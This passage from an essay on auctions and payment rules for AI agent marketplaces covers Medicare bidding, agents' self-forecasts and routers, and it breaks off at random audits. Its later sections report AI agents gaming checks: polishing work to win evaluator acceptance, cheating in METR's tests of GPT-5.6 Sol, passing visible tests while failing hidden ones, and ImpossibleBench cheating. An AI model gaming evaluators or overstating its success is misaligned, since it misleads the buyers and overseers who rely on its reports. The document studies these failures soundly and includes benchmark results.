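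In an earlier theory by Bajari and Tadelis, the best contract depends on how complex the project is. For a simple project, the buyer should pay for a detailed design and then agree a fixed price. For a complex one, the buyer should spend less on the design and reimburse the contractor's costs, which makes changes easier to agree. The Californian data fit this theory.

The Californian evidence is limited because it covers how owners chose their builders, not how the buildings turned out. An owner may negotiate because it is in a hurry or because it values the reputation of a builder it has worked with before. But private owners have no official rule to satisfy, so the fact that so many avoided auctions is a reason to doubt that auctions suit complex work.

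### Bids that do not bind

The lowest bidders in Turin had to sign a contract, but Medicare, the American health insurance scheme, ran auctions in which winners could withdraw. It had long paid for equipment such as wheelchairs and oxygen concentrators according to a list of fees. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Durable Medical Equipment* cites federal studies that found these fees to be above market prices. Medicare started to replace them with competitive bidding in July 2008, suspended the programme because of problems with its introduction, and held new auctions in nine metropolitan areas in November 2009.

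*Getting the Price Right* (2022) studies the effects of a Medicare programme in which suppliers bid a price for each product and Medicare selected the lowest bids until the winners could meet demand. Medicare then paid every winner the median of the winning bids, and any winner could decline to supply at that price.

Suppose Medicare needs five suppliers and seven firms have costs of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If they all bid their costs, the five cheapest win and Medicare pays each the median winning bid, 30. The firms with costs of 40 and 50 would lose money at that price, so they withdraw and Medicare has only three suppliers.

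If the firm with a cost of 60 bids 1, it displaces the firm with a cost of 50. The winning bids are then 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the price falls to 20, at which only two firms can supply without a loss. The firm that bid 1 withdraws and loses nothing. It would have kept the contract if the price had been above 60, so its low bid gave it a chance of profit with no risk of loss.

Binding bids and a different price rule would prevent both problems. If Medicare pays the lowest losing bid, honest bidding produces a price of 60 and all five winners make a profit. A firm with a cost of 60 that bids 1 would have to supply at 50 and lose 10. In *Designed to Fail*, Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman compare the two designs and show that under Medicare's rules high-cost firms can displace low-cost ones, and that lowball bids are rational when bids are not binding.

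In *The CMS Auction*, Merlob, Plott and Zhang tested the rules in a laboratory (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare). Volunteers in groups of 12 or 16 each received a random cost for supplying an imaginary product and could earn modest amounts of cash. They compared Medicare's rules with other designs, including an auction in which bids were binding and the lowest losing bid set the price.

The volunteers behaved much as the theory predicts. According to the news article *An Uncertain Prognosis for Medicare Auctions*, many high-cost bidders submitted lowball bids, and bids gradually fell to a very low level when the experimenters repeated the auctions. Medicare's rules produced neither competitive prices nor enough supply, and the auction with binding bids did significantly better on every measure of efficiency.

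Auction specialists had already objected. Cramton told Congress that 167 of them wrote to congressional committees in 2010, and that a group of 244, including four Nobel laureates, wrote to the White House in June 2011.

The real programme did better than these warnings suggest. Medicare's actuaries estimated that the first round reduced spending by $202 million in 2011 (House Ways and Means Committee hearing record, 2017). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Full Steam Ahead!* says that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no evidence that patients had less access to equipment or worse health. In a later report, GAO found that most average payment amounts for common items had fallen over successive rounds.

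These results do not show that the auction design was sound. The old fees were based on suppliers' 1980s charges, adjusted for inflation, so even a poor auction could have saved money. Unlike the volunteers in the experiment, Medicare's suppliers also had to be accredited and meet financial standards, and they had businesses to protect. The experiment shows what happens with non-binding bids when nothing else restrains the bidders, which may be closer to the situation of an anonymous agent on a new marketplace.

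### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent can bid on a thousand tasks at once, see which ones it wins and at what price, and drop the ones it doesn't want. If there is no penalty for dropping a task, its bids are as unreliable as those in the Medicare experiment. A small deposit that the agent forfeits if it withdraws would prevent this, but holding the buyer's payment in escrow does not. The marketplace can easily tell whether an agent has withdrawn, even if it cannot judge the quality of the work.

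Low bidding costs may also attract unreliable agents. The outside firms in the defence study could prepare a bid for almost nothing and were more prone to overruns. Most AI agents will be able to bid just as cheaply on any task a buyer advertises. If the least reliable agents are also the most willing to bid, as in that study, advertising a complex task more widely would lower its price and raise the chance of a bad result.

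Incomplete specifications are at least as common in software as in roadworks. Suppose a buyer asks for a program that imports customer records but forgets to say how to handle duplicates. An agent that notices the gap and includes the extra work bids 12, but one that ignores it bids 8 and wins. The buyer later pays 6 to have duplicates handled, for a total of 14. If the buyer instead works through the task in conversation with one agent and pays for the tokens used, the arrangement is closer to the cost-reimbursement contract that Bajari and Tadelis recommend for complex projects.

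AI agents are much easier to replace than builders. Decarolis explains that Italian authorities often accepted contractors' requests for extra money because the contractors had the advantage once work had begun. A buyer can usually give an agent's task to another agent the same day, so the first agent has less power to demand more money. The buyer's advantage shrinks on long projects, where a new agent would have to take over a large amount of unfamiliar work.

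Cheap rework can also make up for much of the harm from awarding a task to the lowest bidder. In the example of agents A, B and C, a buyer who runs a single second-price auction hires A for 30 and gains nothing on average.

Suppose the buyer can test the result at once and, if the work fails, hold another auction without A. B then wins and receives 40. If B fails too, the buyer pays C its bid of 40. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2.8%, so the work is worth 97.2 on average. The buyer pays an average of 30 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.28 × 40 = 69.2 and gains 28, even though it pays for every failed attempt. The total surplus is 45, close to the 50 from hiring C at the start.

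This calculation assumes that agents still bid their costs when they know a second auction may follow, that one agent's failure does not make another's more likely, and that failed attempts do no harm. It also requires a reliable test, because without one the buyer does not know when to try again. A buyer that has such a test could pay on results anyway. For work that is hard to test, such as a security review or a strategy paper, the evidence on complex services is therefore a better guide than the ease of rerunning an agent.

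Buyers of AI work may also find it harder to check low bids. Turin's engineers spent weeks checking bids for contracts worth hundreds of thousands of euros, which would not be worthwhile for a five-dollar task. Decarolis suggests that Italian authorities share a central office for checking bids, to spread its fixed cost over many auctions. A marketplace could spread the cost of checking in the same way by testing each agent once on sample tasks and publishing the results to all buyers.

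### A field test with AI agents

All of these studies are about human contractors or volunteers. The most informative experiment on AI agents would be to randomly assign real marketplace tasks to different award rules, such as the lowest bid, a price floor, or a fixed fee for an agent chosen by lot. People who do not know the bids or the rule would then judge the work.

The experiment could be fairly small and still detect a substantial effect. If the lowest bidder succeeds in 60% of tasks and a randomly chosen agent in 70%, researchers would need about 350 tasks under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many tasks.

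With AI agents, unlike with builders, researchers can also pay the losing bidders to do the same task and compare the results. This would show directly whether agents that bid low do worse work. Lopomo and colleagues had to assume the strength of that link when they applied their design to Italy. The comparison would also show whether the link is stronger for complex tasks, as it appears to be in defence contracts.

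Those extra attempts would measure only differences between agents. To find out whether competition makes the same agent cut corners, the experimenters would have to vary the number of rivals and the fee while keeping the agent and its model version the same. They would also have to hide which tasks belonged to the experiment, since an agent might work harder on those. For code, the judges should look again after several months of use, when faults that the first tests missed have had time to appear.

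## Whether AI agents know what they can do, and whether a central router knows better

Payment on results gives an agent a reason to state its chances of success honestly, but this helps the buyer only if the agent can judge those chances. An agent that honestly expects to succeed 85% of the time but succeeds 60% of the time can outbid a better agent, just as a dishonest agent could. Some researchers would therefore leave the choice to a router, a central program that assigns each task to an agent without asking for bids.

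### An honest mistake that wins the job

Suppose agent B sincerely believes it succeeds 85% of the time, although its real rate is still 60%. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, its score is 85 − 30 = 55, which beats C's 50. B then loses 20 on average, just as it did when it won by lying, and the total surplus falls from 50 to 30.

The mistake costs the buyer nothing as long as B pays its debts. If B cannot pay, B breaks even, so its owner sees no losses that would reveal the mistake.

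Auctions favour agents that overrate themselves, even when underrating is just as common. Suppose ten agents all have a cost of 30 and a success rate of 60%, and each misjudges its rate by 10 points, equally likely to be too high or too low. In 99% of auctions, at least two of them will estimate their rate at 70%. The winner and the runner-up then both score 40, so the winner receives 60 on success and owes 40 on failure. After covering its cost, it loses 10 on average.

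An agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were could avoid this loss by moving each one towards its usual success rate. Its forecasts would then be well calibrated, meaning the chances it states match how often it succeeds. Even a well-calibrated agent should be wary of winning if its rivals may know something about the task that it doesn't. If nine agents state low chances because they noticed a trap in the specification, an agent that missed the trap will win by stating a higher chance.

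The bidder who most overestimates an item's value often wins the auction and overpays, which economists call the winner's curse. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that language models are prone to it too. In its experiments, ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid against programs that stood in for human bidders, for items that were worth the same to every bidder. The models held back somewhat but still bid too much when they thought an item was valuable. Feedback on the outcomes of earlier auctions reduced the problem.

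### Forecasts before the work starts

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether current models can predict their own performance. The 93 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, where tests show whether a fix works. Each of six models read the task descriptions and estimated, for each task, the probability that it could fix the bug in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need. The table compares these estimates with the models' results. The last column comes from a simulation described below.

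| Model | Average stated chance | Pass rate | Tokens expected | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
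| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' pass rates differ by no more than about 5 points, but their stated chances of passing differ by more than 30 points. A buyer who relied on the forecasts would therefore see large differences in ability that did not exist. Every model also underestimated its token use, and Gemini used about 31 times as many tokens as it forecast. An agent that set its price from such a forecast would badly underprice the work.

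Only the two Claude models forecast better than someone who always stated the average pass rate. Some of the underconfidence may come from the set-up, because the question did not describe the tools that let the models run the tests and revise their fixes. In a weaker environment, GPT-5.2 solved 24 of 50 tasks (48%), so its average forecast of 63% would have been too high there.

The problem is worse on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes are longer and usually involve several files. Before any work began, an agent explored the code and estimated the chance that an agent running on the same model would succeed. Two of the models also appear in Fradkin and Krishnan's study, and a third is closely related to one that does.

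| Model | Easier tasks: stated | Easier tasks: passed | Harder tasks: stated | Harder tasks: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (easier), GPT-5.2-Codex (harder) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

Success rates fell by about 50 points, but Claude's stated confidence fell by only 13 and the other two models' confidence rose. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked their questions differently, but the forecasts seem to depend much more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. A buyer that used easy work to learn how far to discount an agent's claims would discount them far too little on hard work.

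A biased forecast could still be useful if it were higher for tasks the agent can do than for tasks it can't. Kaddour and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is chance. It was 62% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini, with wide margins of error. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents' stated confidence helpful for ranking but too high to use as a probability without correction.

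Penalties for failure do not necessarily make agents more realistic about their abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks of which each model could do about half, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts.

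Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to accept fewer contracts and made much more money, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success. They would therefore probably respond to penalties as Porter and colleagues' theory assumes, but they would base their decisions on inflated estimates.

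Letting agents start the work before they bid may not help either. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on longer coding tasks. In their tests of single-step tasks, newer and larger models were generally no better at forecasting their own success, though Claude models showed a trend of improvement. Models released since the study may forecast better.

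### From forecasts to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan used the models' forecasts to simulate auctions. Each auction had one model and a secret maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. The model won if its bid was below the maximum, and it then received the maximum price for a success and paid a $2 penalty for a failure. Fradkin and Krishnan did not ask the models for bids. They computed the price at which each model would break even if its forecasts were right:

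bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is the stated chance of success.

Gemini's average forecast of 92.9% makes this bid about $0.15 before token costs, and the random maximum exceeds that 85% of the time. GPT-5.2's average of 63.2% makes it $1.16, which is above any possible maximum. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they passed the same share of tasks. A model that always forecast its true pass rate of 80.6% would have bid about $0.48 and won about half the time.

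GPT-5.2 was too pessimistic to win much work and earned less than 1 cent per task. It would have earned about 39 cents if it had known in advance which tasks it could solve. Gemini earned the most, 30 cents per task according to the paper, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the rules. If Gemini paid a $2 penalty on a fifth of the tasks it won, it should have earned about 7 cents per task. The paper's figure could be right if Gemini's failures were mostly on tasks it did not win.

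Because a formula produced the bids, this simulation measures the effect of ignorance, not lying. It also has no rival bidders, so it cannot show an overconfident model taking work from a better one.

In a second round, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a note on its record on the other tasks, including its pass rate, its average stated confidence and how far it usually underestimated its token use. The models' average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the average pass rate of 79.0%, but their average profit stayed at about 8 cents. A model could learn from its note how often it succeeds, but not which of the remaining tasks it would fail.

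### Paying for accurate forecasts

If agents forecast badly, a buyer might reward them for forecasting well. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to its forecast and the actual result. Under the best-known one, the Brier rule, an agent that states a chance c receives 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If its true chance is p, its average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

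which is highest when c equals p.

Training can make a model better at predicting its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model on tasks in a simulated household. At every step, the model estimated its chance of completing the whole task, and it was rewarded for accurate estimates as well as for success. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model still completed as many tasks as before.

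The trained model could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. A bidder mainly needs the first skill, so this result is encouraging, but the model was far smaller than the ones agents normally run on, and the tasks were artificial.

A bidder can win a job by sounding confident, an incentive the model didn't have during training. Suppose the buyer hires the agent with the highest score, pays it a flat fee of 40 and adds a bonus of up to 10 under the Brier rule. If B honestly states 60%, C wins and B earns nothing. If B claims 85%, it wins the job and makes an average profit of 17, even though its average bonus is 7.0 instead of the 7.6 it would get if it were hired on an honest forecast. A bigger bonus would strengthen B's incentive to win.

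The bonus fails because B's forecast helps decide who gets the job, and the buyer sees the result only for the agent it hires. Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 for an expert whose forecasts guide someone else's decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that rewarding accuracy can lead an expert to recommend a bad choice because its outcome is easy to predict.

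Suppose a buyer pays an adviser to recommend an agent and forecast its chance of success. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecast earns the adviser 0.91 on average if it recommends C, 0.79 if it recommends A and 0.76 if it recommends B. Recommending an agent that always fails would earn the maximum of 1, because the adviser could correctly forecast a 0% chance of success. A company that sells routing services would also be tempted to recommend predictable agents, even bad ones, if its customers paid it for accurate forecasts.

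Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule rewards honest recommendations, the only forecast it can also reward for honesty is the expected value of the choice. Such rules amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. With a 10% share of the surplus, the adviser would earn 5 by recommending C, 3 by recommending B and 1 by recommending A. If the buyer offers more shares at rising prices, the adviser buys until the price exceeds what it expects a share to return, which reveals its estimate of the project's value. When there are several advisers, none may hold a position that profits from the project's failure.

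Porter and colleagues' rule is consistent with this result, since it sells the winner the whole project and reveals only the surplus each agent expects.

Another method, which Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute to Chen, Kash and others, gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the reward by that chance. The buyer might hire C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. When it hires B, it multiplies B's bonus by 20, so B's average bonus no longer depends on how likely B is to be hired. But the average surplus falls from 50 to 47, and a bonus of 10 can become 200.

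A bidder that also profits from the job would still have a reason to exaggerate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who, like bidders, have a stake in the decision, but no payment rule can elicit knowledge that an agent lacks.

### The case for a router

A router can see how each agent has done on tasks from many buyers and use that record to estimate the agent's chances of success, so agents don't need to know their own abilities. It also has no reason to overrate an agent, unless its owner sells agents too. Fradkin and Krishnan acknowledge the objection that whoever runs a marketplace can simply test the leading models, since only a few companies make them.

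Their own results lend this objection some support. A router that used only each model's pass rate would have forecast better than four of the six models did. There may also be little to gain from matching each task to the right model. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 with the full set of tools solved 37 on its own. A router that always picked a model able to do the task would have solved 42, which is also the most a market could solve with the same models.

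Fradkin and Krishnan reply that it is hard to predict from public information which tasks a model will solve. They add that an agent consists of a model plus the tools, instructions and data that its owner supplies, and an outside router may know little about these additions. In their experiments, for example, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the 50 tasks with the full set of tools but only 24 with a limited one.

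Zhang and colleagues likewise expect an agent's view of its own ability to be more accurate than its reputation, because the agent can draw on private tests as well as its public record. They assume this in their model but did not measure it. The assumption is most plausible for new agents, which have no public record.

It would be valuable for agents to know exactly which tasks they can do. Fradkin and Krishnan model a market in which each agent knows whether it can do a given task and gets paid only for success, so it bids its cost on tasks it can do and doesn't bid on the rest. Suppose only A and C are available and their chances of success are independent. A, which is cheaper, does the 30% of tasks it can do, and C does 90% of the rest. The average surplus is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 60 = 61.8, compared with 50 from always hiring C and 33 from running both agents on every task.

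The models in the study fall far short of this ideal, but their owners may know more about what the models can do. Fradkin and Krishnan asked the models to forecast from a task description. An owner could instead keep records of its agent's past work, run the agent on similar tasks and use the results to calculate a bid. No study covered here compares such a bid with a router's estimate.

### A router and a market on the same tasks

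Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a working version of their market on the same 50 tasks. Each of the six models stated a price and its chance of success, and the task went to the model with the highest value of

p × (90 − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost,

where 90 is the value of a solved task in the market's internal credits. The penalty increased with the stated chance p, to discourage overconfidence. The winner had one chance to submit a fix, without being able to run the tests first. If it failed, a different model could make a second attempt. The operator paid all the running costs, so no owner had money at risk.

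In the first run, the market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved 24 under the same conditions. But the market could use six models and bring in a new one after a failure. To test whether the bidding itself helped, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced it with a router and kept everything else the same. The router was a single request to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks, the models' names, hints about their costs and summaries of their past work, and assigned the tasks.

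| How the market chose a model | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Bids, first run | 29 |
| Bids, repeated for comparison with the router | 23 |
| Router | 27 |
| Bids, after each model read a note on its past record | 28 |

The router succeeded on four more tasks than the matched run of the market, but two runs of the same market differed by six. If each run were an independent sample of 50 tasks with a success rate near one half, chance alone would typically make two runs differ by about five tasks. Reliably detecting a true difference of 8 percentage points, as between 23 and 27 out of 50, would take about 600 tasks under each rule.

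The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the router or the market is better, but it gives some reason to think that the gain in the first run came from having several models rather than from the bids. According to Fradkin and Krishnan, the repeated run did worse because Gemini bid aggressively, which won it more tasks, but it solved few of them and crowded out better-suited models. The same thing happens when agent B beats C in the example, except that here the overconfident bidder faced no penalty for its mistakes.

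The note on past records seems to have helped, though the improvement was again smaller than the gap between the two identical runs. The note gave the model its pass rate on other tasks, reduced for any past overconfidence, with an instruction to state a higher chance of success only if the task looked unusually easy. The bids therefore depend partly on a central record, as the router's choices do. Fradkin and Krishnan expect a mature market to combine bidding with central records by giving each agent a quality score, based on how well its past forecasts matched its results, and using that score to rank its bids.

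### Correcting bids before ranking them

*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that corrects models' bids instead of relying on the models to correct themselves. It breaks a question into steps and asks each available model to rate, from 0 to 1, its confidence that it can do a given step. It then adjusts these ratings by comparing the models' stated confidence with their actual success on public benchmarks. The adjustment differs between groups of similar tasks. Where a reliable check exists, such as a set of tests for a program, the system can also update the adjustment after each result.

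Agora gives the step to the model with the highest value of

(adjusted confidence)^γ − β × cost,

where cost combines price and speed. The exponent γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of small differences between high levels of confidence. A larger β favours cheaper and faster models. In one test, raising β from 0.001 to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 55.3% to 51.1%.

The adjustment brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy. For Grok 4.1, the average gap between the two fell from 0.222 to 0.023. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or successful tasks on five benchmarks for a strong single model and for the auction with and without the adjustment.

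| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on figures and tables in scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

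When it used raw confidence, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks. Adjusting the confidence improved the auction's results on all five. This is the best evidence here that overconfident bids lead to bad choices and that a central record can prevent some of them.

The gains over the single model are less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, breaking questions into steps accounted for about half of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues report that updating the adjustment with the correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.9%, but a buyer would seldom have those answers.

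The gain over a single model was largest on SPIQA, where Grok was better at finding the relevant figure or table in a paper and Qwen was better at reasoning about it. Agora gave Grok 81% of the searches and Qwen about a third of the reasoning tasks, mostly the harder ones. On SciCode, the adjustment barely helped because Zhou and colleagues had derived it from programming competitions, not scientific code. A marketplace that corrected bids on difficult jobs using records from easy ones would have the same problem.

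Even an accurate correction of confidence scores may do little to help a buyer choose an agent. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to GPT's reviews of finished work, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original reviews scored a successful fix above a failed one only 58% of the time. A correction that lowers all the scores in the same way leaves their order unchanged, so a buyer is no better able to tell which fixes to trust.

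Agora is in effect a router that queries the models first. The models earn nothing by winning, so they have no incentive to work around the adjustment. In a real market, if a platform marked B's claims of 85% down to 60%, B's owner could have it claim 99% instead. The platform could respond by keeping a separate record for each agent and updating it after every job. Twenty jobs could be enough to show that B's original claims were too high, because an agent with a true success rate of 85% would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at 12 or fewer. To keep such a record, the platform needs a reliable verdict on each job.

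## What happens when the quality check can be gamed

A marketplace that pays agents for results, or keeps records of their work, relies on an evaluator to judge each job. Porter and colleagues' payment rule assumes that the evaluator is always right. If the evaluator can be wrong, and agents can learn what it accepts, an agent may earn as much from work that only looks good as from work that is good.

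### Bidding on the chance of acceptance

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* replaces the actual result in that rule with the judgment of an imperfect evaluator. The winner's payment is V − H if the evaluator accepts its work and −H if it doesn't, where V is the value of the task and H is the runner-up score.

This rule uses three probabilities, where Porter and colleagues' rule uses one. The work is good with probability p, the evaluator accepts it with probability h, and the agent believes the probability of acceptance is g. A winning agent with cost c expects an average profit of V × g − c − H. By the same argument as before, its best bid is V × g − c, whatever its rivals do, so the bid doesn't depend on the true quality p.

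It does matter to the buyer, who gets work worth V × p on average and pays V × h − H. The buyer's average gain is therefore

H + V × (p − h).

With a perfect evaluator this is H, as under the original rule. If the evaluator accepts the winner's work 10 percentage points more often than the work is good, the buyer loses a tenth of V. The buyer won't lose money on average if the evaluator errs on the strict side, or if H is large enough to cover the most the evaluator's errors could cost.

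Errors can also give the job to the wrong agent. The paper proves a limit on the surplus lost in this way:

loss ≤ 2 × V × L × (M_post + M_ante).

M_post is the typical size of the evaluator's errors, and M_ante is the typical size of the errors made by the agent who is worst at predicting the evaluator. Both are measured on a scale of how far an agent's ability exceeds the task's difficulty. L is the most the chance of success can change per unit on that scale. The loss grows at most in proportion to the task's value and to the sum of the two errors. The factor of 2 allows for the best agent looking worse than it is while another looks better than it is. On the logistic curve, a common S-shaped link between ability and success, L is 1/4. If both errors are 0.2, the loss on a task worth 100 is then at most 20. If the errors have opposite signs, as when a lenient evaluator meets agents who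 expect a strict one, only the larger error counts.

One of the paper's three tests of the mechanism was a simulation in which five agents competed for a task worth 20. The best agent succeeded 95% of the time and produced a surplus of 5.25, while the next best succeeded 88% of the time and produced 4.81, so a small error could reverse their order. As the evaluator became noisier, agents that allowed for its errors when they bid did almost as well as agents that knew their exact chances of acceptance. Agents that ignored the errors did much worse.

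The second test used recorded answers from 11 language models to questions from six benchmarks. A small neural network stood in for each provider and predicted from the question whether its model would answer correctly. Another small network, the evaluator, judged the answers. Across a range of costs, the auction produced higher average quality than five central routers on all six benchmarks. Scores ran from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the auction led the best router by 0.030 on a programming benchmark and 0.017 on school mathematics. On the other four, its lead was at most 0.005, which is close to a tie. The models were old, from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

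In the third test, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, helped grade mathematics and programming answers. The experimenters varied how much its opinion counted relative to the correct answer, and the auction lost less surplus than the other methods at every weight.

All three tests treat the evaluator's errors as noise. The theory assumes that the errors follow the same distribution for every agent and that no agent can influence them. In the second test, the models had written their answers before there was any auction, so none of them had tried to please the evaluator. The paper acknowledges at the end that providers may optimise for the evaluator rather than the user's needs, but neither the proofs nor the experiments cover that case.

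### What polishing does to the auction

Suppose agent A learns to polish its work, meaning to make the evaluator more likely to accept it without improving it. A still does good work only 30% of the time, but the evaluator now accepts 80% of A's work. Agents B and C work honestly, and the evaluator judges their work correctly.

| Agent | Cost | Accepted | Good | Score in the auction | True surplus |
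|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, polishing | 20 | 80% | 30% | 60 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 60% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 90% | 90% | 50 | 50 |

A wins, and C has the runner-up score of 50. A receives 50 if the evaluator accepts its work and owes 50 if not, so it receives 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 on average. The work is also worth 30 on average, so the buyer gains 0, and the total surplus is 10. The lowest-price auction gave the same result.

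A deposit does not help, because A can already pay its debts. When A lied about its success rate under a perfect evaluator, it lost 40 on average. Here A accurately reports the only thing that affects its pay, and it makes a profit of 10.

If every agent could reach the same acceptance rate by polishing its work, the check would no longer separate good work from bad, and payment on results would become a lowest-price auction again. At a rate of 95% for all three, the scores would be 75, 65 and 55, so A would win and receive 30 on average, which is B's cost.

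The best agent has the same incentive to cheat. Suppose A and B are honest and C wins, with a runner-up score of 30. C can skip its checks, which cuts its cost to 20 and its true success rate to 30%, and polish its results so that the evaluator accepts 80% of them. C's average profit rises from 20 to 30, while the buyer goes from an average gain of 30 to an average loss of 20.

The limit on lost surplus still holds in this example, but it is too loose to be useful. The difference between 30% and 80% on the logistic scale is about 2.23, so the limit is about 112, which is more than the task is worth, while the actual loss is 40.

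Polishing can hurt an honest agent even when the polisher loses. A needs an acceptance rate above 70% to beat C. If it reaches only 69%, C still wins the job, but the runner-up score is now 49, so C's average profit drops from 20 to 1. The buyer gains 49 instead of 30, and C may reconsider whether to keep bidding in this marketplace.

### Evidence from tests of AI agents

Language-model agents sometimes pass checks without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other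 public model it had evaluated with the same tools, and the time horizon estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it believes that a task's instructions and exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. The size of the difference matters to a buyer because an evaluator that checked only whether the tests passed would have put the model's time horizon more than twenty times higher than one that also caught the cheating.

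*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small tool that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together, which the instructions also required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often a much lower share of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, a widely used agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points.

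The gap was never more than 21 points on tasks that take under 10,000 lines of code, but it reached 100 points on some that take over 25,000. Task size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it poorly predicts the gap on any particular job. Giving agents more attempts to improve their work did not close the gap. For one agent, the gap was largest when the procedure kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. An auction that favours whatever the evaluator is most likely to accept may have a similar effect.

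Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, which probably overstates how much gaming occurred. They did find deliberate cheating, but an agent can also build every feature honestly and fail to make them work together, which leaves the buyer no better off than cheating would.

Tests can also accept inadequate work when no one is gaming them. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written bug fixes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each fix. METR also adjusted for how often they rejected the original human fixes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and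 many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The six models in Fradkin and Krishnan's study passed about 80% of tasks from the same family of tests, so a project's own developers would probably have accepted noticeably fewer of their fixes.

Results differ on whether stronger models game checks less. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that an agent could pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more often. Both results can be true because a strong model has less need to cheat on a task it can do, but may be better at finding a way to pass one it can't.

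### Random audits

The buyer can let the ordinary evaluator handle every job and check a few at random with a more careful method. Suppose an agent saves s by cheating. If the buyer audits a share a of jobs, an audit detects cheating with probability d, and the penalty is F, then cheating does not pay as long as

a × d × F > s.

The table shows the share of jobs the buyer must audit to cancel out a saving of 10. The buyer must audit slightly more than that to make cheating unprofitable on average.

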